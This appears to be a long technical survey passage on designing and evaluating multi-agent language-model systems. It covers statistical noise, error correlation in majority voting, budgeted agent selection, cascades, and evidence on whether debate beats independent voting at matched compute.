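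Answering each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise without new questions. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds. When most of the noise comes from the models' randomness rather than the choice of questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that averaging 36 answers would let a tester detect effects about a quarter as large as with one answer. However, repeats don't count as extra questions, and neither do several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

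A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain the frontier gap is. The designer draws questions at random from the original list, allowing repeats, to make a new list of the same length. The designer then refits the frontier and recalculates the gap using both systems' recorded answers to those questions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where a formula works as well, but a gap measured against a fitted curve has no simple formula. If questions come in groups, the designer should redraw whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this and also adjusts for the number of comparisons, so that a lucky result among many doesn't pass as significant.

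Designers should tune stopping thresholds, prompts and the number of agents on questions that are not in the final test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a designer who tries 20 systems, none of them better than the baseline, and picks the one that does best on 100 development questions. The winner's lead over the baseline was on average 6.9 points larger on those questions than on fresh ones. A designer who relied on the development result wrongly concluded that the system was better 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when using fresh questions. The search and final test together used 5.8 times as much compute as the final test alone, and a fair baseline should get a similar allowance for tuning.

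### Testing with irrelevant messages

A debate can beat a fair baseline for reasons unrelated to the content of its messages. Each agent gets another attempt, with a longer prompt and a request to reconsider, and that alone changes some answers. To separate this effect from that of the messages' content, the designer reruns the debate with the same agents, rounds and instructions, but replaces each message with one of the same length from a different question.

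Suppose the matched vote is right 71% of the time, the debate with irrelevant messages 66% and the real debate 74%. Reading and revising alone then lower accuracy by 5 points, and the content of the messages raises it by 8, for a net gain of 3. If the debate with irrelevant messages had also reached 74%, there would be no evidence that the content helped. The real debate has to beat both baselines before a designer can credit communication with the gain.

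Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched the length of the replacement messages in characters, but on one task the agents who read them used 48% more tokens than those in the real debate. Counting tokens and checking the totals afterwards would catch this. The borrowed text can also point toward an answer, as it could in that task, where the same four candidate names appeared in every question. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text. On a multiple-choice test, it avoids part of this problem by borrowing only from questions with a different correct answer.

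Irrelevant reasoning may still help a little, because a coherent solution to another problem may contain a useful arithmetic step or a clearer format (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026, *The Cost of Consensus*). This makes a control that uses irrelevant reasoning harder to beat, so beating it is stronger evidence for debate. The paper adds another control, in which each agent sees the same revision prompt and its own previous answer but no messages, to measure the effect of a second attempt alone.

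The control can also disturb agents too little. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message from another question changed fewer of the receiving agent's answers than the real message did in every group of questions tested, so the researchers also reran the agent with the answer options in a different order. They then calculated how many more questions the agent would get right if someone who knew the answers chose between its original and changed answers each time. Reordering the options and adding an irrelevant message produced about as large a potential gain as real communication did, so a designer who finds such a gain shouldn't assume that the messages created it.

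## Choosing which agents to run

A designer can choose the agents before the first call or revise the choice after each round. Either way, it is easy to find out how much compute an agent uses and how accurate it is. It is harder to find out how often the agent gets the same questions wrong as the agents already chosen, and this overlap can determine whether adding it is worth the compute.

### How shared errors limit a vote

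Error correlation, ρ, is 0 when agents err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. A simple model shows what it does to a vote. On a share ρ of questions, all the agents give the same answer, which is right as often as a single agent's would be. On the rest, they answer independently. If each agent is right with probability p, and M is the accuracy of a majority vote among independent agents, then

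accuracy of the vote = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × M

On a question with two possible answers, if each agent is right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.4, a majority vote of five agents is right 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.837 = 78.2% of the time, about the same as three independent votes (78.4%). As more agents vote, M approaches 1, so the accuracy approaches a ceiling of 0.28 + 0.60 = 88%.

| Votes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
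| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.0% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 94% | 88% | 76% |

The best number of agents falls as ρ rises. Suppose a right answer scores 1, each call subtracts 0.02, and the designer has to fix the number of votes in advance. Then five votes are best at ρ = 0, three at ρ = 0.4 and one at ρ = 0.8.

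The ceiling depends on how agents come to share errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all models, and that each model also has its own independent luck. When a question is hard enough, most models get it wrong and extra votes don't help. With 70% accuracy and a hidden correlation of 0.4, their formula gives a ceiling of 79.6%, compared with 88% under the simple model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, also find that when agents share errors, a majority vote still has some error however many voters are added.

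A common shorthand is the effective number of votes, K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between them. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it as the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. At ρ = 0.4, five votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ = 2.5 however many votes are added. The formula is a rough guide to accuracy, because in the simple model those five votes are as accurate as three independent ones.

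### Estimating ρ from logged answers

To estimate ρ, a designer needs a set of questions with known answers that every candidate model has attempted. For each pair of models, let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies and b the share of questions that both get right. Then

ρ = (b − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, and both are right on 574, ρ is (0.574 − 0.7²) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.4. With more than two models, the designer averages ρ over all pairs. To measure ρ for repeated samples of one model, the designer pairs its first and second answers to each question. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applies the method to stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using only the stocks and dates for which all three made a prediction. With 100 questions, an estimate can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

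Published values of ρ come on two scales. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics. The formula above gave an average correlation of 0.53. For the same answers, the correlation in hidden difficulty, which Turkmen and colleagues use, was 0.78. Putting a value from one scale into a formula meant for the other gives badly wrong predictions.

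Even a correct ρ doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be, because it describes only pairs of models. For example, in two pools of three models, every model could be right on half the questions and every pair could have ρ = 0. If all three models in the first pool are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is right on the rest, a majority vote scores 25%. If all three in the second pool are wrong on a quarter and exactly two are right on the rest, it scores 75%.

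Designers should therefore also count how often all the models get the same question wrong, a rate Chen calls β. Voting, or any other method that returns one of the models' answers, can score at most 1 − β. In the mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, which is 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection among the 67 models' answers would have added 11.2 points.

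Selection gains much less in practice. Chen trained a program to pick one of 15 models for each question, and it scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, but it chose the same model every time.

### When mixing models lowers ρ

Repeated samples of one model share its weaknesses, so adding a second model of similar quality usually lowers ρ. In one of Chen's tests, ρ was 0.80 between samples of the best model and 0.42 between six models of roughly matched accuracy. Combining three answers from different models beat combining three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 depending on how Chen split the samples. On the mathematics questions, where the different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2.0 points and could have been due to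 chance.

Models from different companies tend to share fewer errors, though how many fewer varies between studies. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues measured hidden correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies. Chen measured correlations in whether answers were right or wrong, and the averages were much closer, at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one mix of tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on MMLU-Pro.

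A lower ρ doesn't guarantee a better vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, ρ fell by 0.175 but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, less than one of the 250 test questions. Such gains may be hard to see because, in the simple model, that fall in ρ adds only 2.4 points at 70% accuracy with five votes, and a slightly weaker second model could cancel it.

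*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds gains of about this size in a larger test. It compares votes among deliberately diverse models with votes among equally capable models not chosen for diversity. The diverse groups scored higher on nine of ten benchmarks, by 0.2 points on grade-school mathematics and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. They scored 1.2 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

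Mixing models also can't fix a vote if most of the wrong votes go to the same answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) shows that more independent votes help if p is greater than κ(1 − p) and hurt if it is smaller, where p is the models' average accuracy on a question and κ is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. With p = 0.4, more votes help if half of the wrong votes agree, since κ(1 − p) is then 0.3, but hurt if 80% agree, since it rises to 0.48.

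### Selection as a knapsack problem

Choosing which agents to run resembles the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The agents are the items, the compute each one uses is its weight, and the compute budget is the limit. Unlike in the standard knapsack problem, an agent's value depends on which other agents are chosen.

A greedy rule handles this by adding, at each step, the agent with the largest gain per unit of cost, given those already chosen. Suppose a test suite can recognize a right answer, so that a question counts as solved if any agent solves it. Three agents' logs on 100 questions might look like this:

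| Agent | Price per question | Solved alone | New after Y | New after Y and Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 cents | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Y | 1 cent | 40 | | |
| Z | 1 cent | 38 | 20 | |

The rule picks Y first because it solves 40 questions for each cent, while X solves 30. It picks Z next because Z adds 20 questions for each cent, while X would add 12.5. Y and Z together solve 60 questions for 2 cents, the same number X solves alone at that price. A designer with 4 cents can add X and solve 75.

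The rule works well here because of diminishing returns, meaning that adding an agent to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, under this condition, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when all agents cost the same. When prices differ, choosing by gain per unit of cost can fail badly. If a weak model solves 30 questions for 1 cent, a strong one solves 90 for 5 cents and the budget is 5 cents, the rule selects the weak model, leaving too little money for the strong one. Taking the better of the greedy set and the best single affordable agent fixes this and guarantees at least 31% of the best possible value.

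Majority voting doesn't meet the condition. As in the small case solved earlier, a second vote adds nothing by itself but a third adds a lot, so a greedy rule that scored agents by what they add to the vote would stop after one agent.

Turkmen and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each set of models on how much its combined answers reveal about the truth (their mutual information). They prove that if errors are independent, the best k models to choose are the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, their greedy rule picks models that add new information. On true-or-false versions of medical exam questions, choosing by accuracy picked four OpenAI models in a row, while the greedy rule picked two, then Qwen, Kimi and Gemini. The greedy rule's five models had a 16.3% error rate, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had a 16.9% error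 rate in one of the runs, so using five models instead of one reduced errors only slightly.

A rule that rewarded accuracy and penalized similar answers did worse. It chose Llama 3.1 8B, which was right 66% of the time, as its second model, and the rule's error rate leveled off at about 17.3%.

### Integer programming and BAMAS

Integer programming can find an exact solution to the knapsack problem when the values of the items add up. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose a team of at least two models within a budget. It ranks the models by their place on a public leaderboard and weights them so that one copy of a better model counts for more than all the copies of worse models that could fit in the budget.

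Suppose the budget is 1,250 millionths of a dollar, a call to DeepSeek-V3 costs 575 millionths, and a call to GPT-4.1 nano costs 210 millionths. The budget could buy at most five nano calls, so nano gets a weight of 1 and DeepSeek a weight of 6, so that one DeepSeek call outweighs all five. The program then picks two DeepSeek agents, with a total weight of 12. A separate trained policy chooses how the agents work together, for example in a line or with one agent criticizing another's answers.

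The program finds the best solution for these weights, but the weights contain no estimate of the team's accuracy or of ρ. In effect, it selects as many top-ranked models as fit in the budget and uses what remains for the next rank.

The reported savings of up to 86% come from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. BAMAS solved 82.6% of them at $0.0005 per task, while MetaGPT, an older multi-agent framework, solved 82.2% at $0.0037. On grade-school mathematics, BAMAS scored 95.3% and cost 62% less than AutoGen, another framework. But it cost only 12% less than two DeepSeek agents run in sequence, which scored 95.1%. All of these comparison systems use more than one agent.

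*MeterRouter*, a later paper on a competing system, added the missing comparison by running BAMAS with three newer models on five benchmarks. BAMAS scored 56.2% at $0.0049 per question, while one call to gpt-oss-120b with step-by-step reasoning scored 63.0% at $0.0018. The paper attributes the result to BAMAS's preference for the top-tier model, MiniMax-M3, which scored only 53.8% by itself with the same prompting. A designer who had tried each model on a sample of the real questions would have seen that gpt-oss-120b did better before building a team.

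Matching models to roles can work better than using the strongest model for every role. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) tune each agent's instructions and model together. Their mixed team averaged 70.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.8 for a team using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, and cost 85.2% less. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with tuned instructions cost about the same as the mixed team and scored 68.3. The mixed team beat the single agent on three of the five benchmarks.

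### Cascades from cheap to strong models

A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model only if the answer looks doubtful. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced FrugalGPT, an early cascade for language models, in 2023. It learned from data when to move on to the next model.

Suppose a cheap model is right 75% of the time, and a strong model is right 92% of the time, costs ten times as much, and solves 70% of the questions the cheap one misses. A cascade runs the cheap model first and passes the question to the strong model if a check rejects the answer. With a perfect check, the cascade passes on a quarter of the questions and scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 92.5%, at 35% of the cost of always using the strong model. If the check passes on a random quarter instead, the cascade costs the same but scores 79.3%.

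Josef Chen's experiments show the same dependence on the check. The cheap model, GPT-5-nano, answered each question five times, and the system sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. This cascade beat a random mix of the two models with the same budget by 11.4 points on questions that Chen had not used to set the threshold. When Chen added noise to this check until it was close to guessing, the lead shrank to about one point.

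Cascades also add waiting time at each step. Hamid, Barot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opti-Q* that answers from early models lengthen the prompts of later ones, so starting with a cheap model can cost more overall. Opti-Q plans the whole mix of models before making any call, much as a database plans a query. It keeps records of how well models and combinations of models have performed on each topic, along with their price, speed and energy use. For a new question, it looks for plans within the user's limits and chooses from those with the best trade-offs.

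The best plan for a history question combined three open models, while two of those models running in parallel were enough for a sports question. At the same cost, Opti-Q's average answer quality was about 58% higher on MMLU-Pro and 41% higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, than that of the strongest budget-aware alternative. These are percentages of the alternative's score, so the gains in points are smaller. A planner like this can't react to a surprising answer, and it has little data on a new model until that model has handled enough questions.

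### Teams of small models

Small models can beat a large one if something can check their work. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Skurikhin, Taylor and DeBardeleben (2026) tested pairs of small models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned letter. Both models answer, and IFEval's own program checks the answers. If both pass, a small judge model picks the better written one. If neither passes, the judge turns the list of violations into advice and the models try again, up to three attempts in all.

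The five teams scored between 95.6% and 97.3%, and the best single model, GPT-5.4, scored 91.5%. The best team also cost less per prompt than GPT-5.4.

The teams' accuracy rose with each attempt, so the feedback loop recovered failed answers. But coordination and judging took about 45% to 47% of all tokens. The test didn't include retries without the judge's advice, so how much the advice itself contributed is unknown.

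The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also uneven, because the single models answered without access to the checking program. If GPT-5.4 could use the program and retry, it would need to fix about half of its own failures to match the weakest team and about 70% to match the strongest. The result is good evidence for using small models on tasks with a reliable automatic check, but much weaker evidence for using them on tasks without one.

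### Signs of a bad pool

A designer can use logged answers to find agents that don't help the pool, without making any new calls, by recalculating the vote with each agent left out in turn. If accuracy stays the same or rises without an agent, that agent isn't worth the compute it uses.

One cause is an agent that repeats the others' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the same Qwen family. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, with errors that the related models shared. Over the whole test, the vote beat the best model by only 0.4 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet their vote did worse than the best model alone, so the vote often missed a right answer that was in the pool.

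The other cause is that a weak agent's vote counts as much as a strong agent's. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time. The vote would be more accurate than the strong model alone only if the two weaker models were each right more than 75% of the time. Weighting the votes can reduce the loss, but many systems count every vote equally. Josef Chen checked all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, and on MMLU-Pro an equal vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member.

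## Deciding whether agents should read each other's work

In debate and mixture-of-agents, the messages that agents read soon add up to many tokens. The three-agent debate worked out earlier uses as many tokens as about 19 independent samples. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good use of compute. In most controlled comparisons, voting over independent samples matches or beats debate with the same compute or less. In a few, agents that read each other's work do better.

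### Why messages may add nothing

If every agent receives the same question and documents, what an agent writes depends only on that prompt and on the model's random choices while writing, which are unrelated to which answer is correct. Its message therefore gives another agent no evidence about the answer that wasn't already in that agent's own prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this with the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. An agent that always drew the best possible conclusion from its prompt would gain nothing from a debate of any length.

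Reading another agent's work can save a model a search, even when that work adds nothing in the information-theoretic sense. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" fully determines its answer, but a language model may not reason well enough to find it. If another agent writes "83 × 97", the model can check the claim with one multiplication.

An agent can also use extra computation without reading other agents' work, by reasoning for longer or answering again. The proof therefore doesn't show whether debate is better than a vote that uses the same number of tokens, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, so the two can only be compared by experiment.

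### How a round changes accuracy

Two rates determine whether a round of reading helps. The correction rate, a, is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one. The corruption rate, b, is the chance that an agent with a right answer abandons it. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

p′ = p + (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a round of debate corrects a fifth of the wrong answers (a = 0.2) and loses a tenth of the right ones (b = 0.1). In a group that is right 80% of the time, the round adds 4 points and subtracts 8, so accuracy falls to 76%. Another round takes it to 73.2%. If the rates stay constant, any group's accuracy moves toward a ÷ (a + b), here 66.7%, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap. A group that starts at 50% therefore rises to 55% and then 58.5%. The stronger group gets worse even though an agent is twice as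 likely to correct a wrong answer as to lose a right one, because the group starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

*The Cost of Consensus* reports both rates for teams of ten copies of one small open model that debated for three rounds. The teams answered questions from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with larger, less common ones, and from hard MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The fourth column below gives the formula's result for the measured rates.

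| Model and test | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Agents drift toward | One answer | Vote after debate | Vote after self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73.2% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42.3% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13.3% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
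| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In all six rows, accuracy moved in the direction the formula gives, rising where a single answer's accuracy was below the drift level and falling where it was above. The rates come from the same debates, so this is more a consistency check than a prediction. The final columns also show team votes, while the drift level applies to individual agents.

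The last column shows results for self-correction, in which each agent revises its own answer twice without reading anyone else's, and the ten agents then vote. Self-correction beat debate in every row and used less than half the tokens, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance.

A debate can also make the vote less accurate without making the individual agents less accurate. Choi and colleagues model an agent that treats each answer it reads as evidence and updates its beliefs to match. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, the expected belief in the right answer stays constant from round to round (a martingale). In their experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents did stay nearly flat. But the agents' answers grow more alike as they read each other's work, so their errors are less independent and voting cancels fewer of them.

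In the earlier table of shared errors, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the accuracy of a five-agent vote from 78.2% to 72.7%. If a debate raised ρ that much, each agent's accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 75% for a vote after the debate to match one taken before it.

### Comparisons in which voting does as well

In an early test, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Du and colleagues' debate with the same prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of the original 100. They reported the results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Three debating agents, which wrote nine responses in total, reached 83.0% accuracy. A vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%, and a vote over three reached 82.5%.

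Choi and colleagues ran two small models on seven tests. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a vote over five answers and 71.5% for a debate that started from the same five answers. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five. Debate did worst relative to voting on simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%.

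The largest of these experiments, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), covers 23 open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. It compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine samples, so both methods produced nine answers. Averaged over four tests, a single agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, and almost all of the extra tokens were text that agents read.

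In that experiment, agents who debated changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, but voting without any messages improved accuracy as much. Ferreira and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy was 84.6% before the agents read each other's answers and 87.2% after one exchange, and it stayed flat through the fifth round.

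Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern in nine published studies. Eight of them contain 474 comparisons between a multi-agent system and either a vote or a single agent with a matched budget. The multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average, and its average was lower in each of the eight studies. It did no better than the baseline in 74% of the comparisons. By a rough test, the baseline was ahead by more than chance would explain in 171 comparisons, and the multi-agent system was in 35. Weak baselines explain many earlier successes. Of 123 multi-agent systems that beat a single answer, 53 lost their lead once the baseline could vote over several samples.

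The 4.2-point average depends heavily on which studies were included. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose them without a systematic search, and six of the nine were skeptical audits. One paper supplied 140 of the 474 comparisons, and without it the gap shrinks to 2.9 points. In the 114 comparisons that matched a specific resource, the gap was only 1.2 points. Results also seem to depend on who runs the test, since one system led its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it and trailed by 2.4 in a later audit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit is good evidence that reported gains often come from weak baselines, but it is not reliable evidence of how often multi-agent systems help in general.

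Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment compared methods at equal total tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds and got 56.7% right, 1.5 points below the voting frontier at the same token count. The interval runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so debate may still have a small advantage. Mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points below the frontier, and its interval excludes zero. All five debating agents agreed on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Voting on the debaters' first answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens and scored 0.8 points lower, a difference well within the noise. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may make better use of what they read.

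### When reading uses up room to think

A model's context window is the most text that one call can hold, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. When the window is tight, every message an agent reads leaves it less room to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this into a theory of when debate can pay. If the window holds W tokens, the question and instructions take q, and each of the other n − 1 agents' messages takes m, then the room left for thinking is

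g = W − q − (n − 1)m

An agent's accuracy is a ceiling, P, multiplied by a function φ(g) that climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. With too little room the agent can't finish its solution, and beyond a certain point more room stops helping. A voter reads no messages, so it has more room, g₀. Debate can win only if reading raises the ceiling by an amount Δ large enough that

Δ × φ(g) > P × (φ(g₀) − φ(g))

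Suppose the ceiling is 80%, φ(g) = g² ÷ (g² + 400²), and the question and each of four messages take 300 tokens apiece. In a 2,000-token window, a voter has 1,700 tokens left for thinking and is right 75.8% of the time. A debating agent, which also reads the messages, has 500 and is right 48.8% of the time. Reading would have to raise the ceiling by 44 points, to 124%, for the debating agent to match the voter, which is impossible. In an 8,000-token window, a rise of about 0.1 points would be enough.

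Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which agents read each other's answers, using five open models on four tasks and varying the window and the number of agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. By a paired test, voting was clearly better in 57% of settings, debate was clearly better in 0.5%, and the rest were too close to call. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 if the settings where reading left almost no room in the window are excluded. At 6,000 tokens the lead was less than one point, but even wide windows only let debate tie with voting, not beat it. When the researchers measured the ceiling directly, reading a peer's answer raised it slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others.

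Current models usually have windows far larger than 6,000 tokens, so space runs short mainly when a designer caps the tokens per call or when the agents write very long reasoning. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, five models wrote so much reasoning that the debate transcript filled windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The agents then returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong, and debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points. When the researchers reran the affected debates with windows of 131,000 tokens, the gap was less than 0.1 points. A designer who sees a debate fail should check for empty answers before concluding that the messages caused the failure.

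### Comparisons in which reading helps

The best general evidence for communication between agents comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who tested 34 configurations of four methods on MMLU-Pro. Mixture-of-agents beat a majority vote by 2.7 points, and debate beat it by 1.3. The best mixture had five models and four layers (16 calls). The best debate had four agents and two rounds, and adding more rounds didn't help. Mixture-of-agents also gave the best trade-offs on a second test, BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers recommend voting for budgets of up to about three times the compute of a single chain.

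Both leads could be due to chance. By the earlier sample-size formula, if the two methods disagree on 10% of questions, a test needs about 1,100 questions to reliably detect a lead of 2.7 points, slightly more than theirs had. It needs more if the methods disagree more often. Each score is also the best of several settings tried on the same questions, which favors methods with more settings to tune.

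Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three features of a task that can also justify communication: agents that hold different evidence, a verifier that can reject wrong changes, and models that make different mistakes.

The argument that messages add no new information fails when each agent has seen something the others haven't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case with five agents choosing among four candidates. Every agent sees four facts that favor a wrong candidate. Six more facts favor the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. Debate got 18.2% of these questions right, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 samples with nearly the same token count. Both did worse than guessing, which would score 25%, and agents reading irrelevant messages scored 24.8%. A single agent with all the facts scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The debating agents mostly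 failed to pass on what they knew, and all five mentioned both of their private facts in only 6% of questions. If the evidence fits in one prompt, a designer should put it there. Splitting it makes sense when it is too large for one window or when agents have to go out and find it, as in Anthropic's research system.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of changes from wrong to right and 10% of changes from right to wrong. The rate of wrong-to-right changes falls from 0.2 to 0.18, the rate of right-to-wrong changes falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the accuracy the group drifts toward rises from 66.7% to 94.7%. A group that starts at 80% now improves to 82.8% in one round instead of falling to 76%. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Over five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. Since nobody has a perfect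 verifier in practice, they also tried having each agent keep its answer if it matched the majority. That raised a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, about level with the vote. A vote with access to the same verifier becomes best-of-N, which is much harder to beat.

Teams of different models debate better than teams of copies of one model. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But mixed teams also vote better. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4%, and a vote over nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. Only one of the team types tested clearly beat its matched vote on any test, by 2.8 points on MMLU. Mixing models helps a vote at least as much as a debate, so it isn't a reason to let agents read each other's work.

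### What the studies held equal

The studies disagree partly because "equal cost" means something different in each.

| Study | What both sides had equal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Responses (nine) | Vote ahead by 5.2 points |
| Choi and colleagues | Agents (five) | Vote ahead by about 3 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Answers written (nine) | Tie |
| Tran and Kiela | Requested thinking tokens | Multi-agent systems 0.7 points behind on average |
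| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | Debate 1.5 points behind, within the noise |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Context window and number of agents | Vote level or ahead in 93% of settings |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated computing time | Debate 1.3 points ahead, mixture-of-agents 2.7 ahead |

In the first three rows, voting used fewer tokens than debate, so a tie or a win for voting counts against debate.

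Wunderlich and colleagues matched the processor time each method would need. Reading long messages adds little to that time, so this measure is more favorable to debate than a token count would be. It is reasonable for someone who runs the hardware, but less so for someone who pays a provider by the token. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because their vote stopped improving at around ten samples and a larger allowance wouldn't have helped it. Their model was also much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, and a larger model may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. No study in the table varies model size and the matched resource together, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

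The token limit on each chain of reasoning also matters. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points when the limit was 100 tokens and trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points when it was 500 or more. Agents that had to stop early apparently used the later rounds to finish their work.

### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

A designer can decide whether agents should debate question by question. The formula for a round suggests debating when the expected gain, (1 − p)a − pb, exceeds a threshold that reflects the compute the round uses. If a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05, agents should debate only when p, the chance that the first answer is right, is below 50%. Wunderlich and colleagues also found larger gains on questions the model was more likely to get wrong. With 15 to 20 times the compute of a single chain, their methods gained 9.0 points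 on questions that the model usually got wrong and 2.2 on those it usually got right.

The difficulty lies in estimating p for each question. A model's own confidence is a poor guide, because models are often sure of wrong answers. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, ask a single agent to answer, argue for an alternative, and then rate its confidence in both. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and contrasts, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether to start a debate among three agents. They trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others. These are the results for medical exam questions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model:

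| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 76.6% | 653 |
| Vote over five answers | 77.3% | 3,482 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 |
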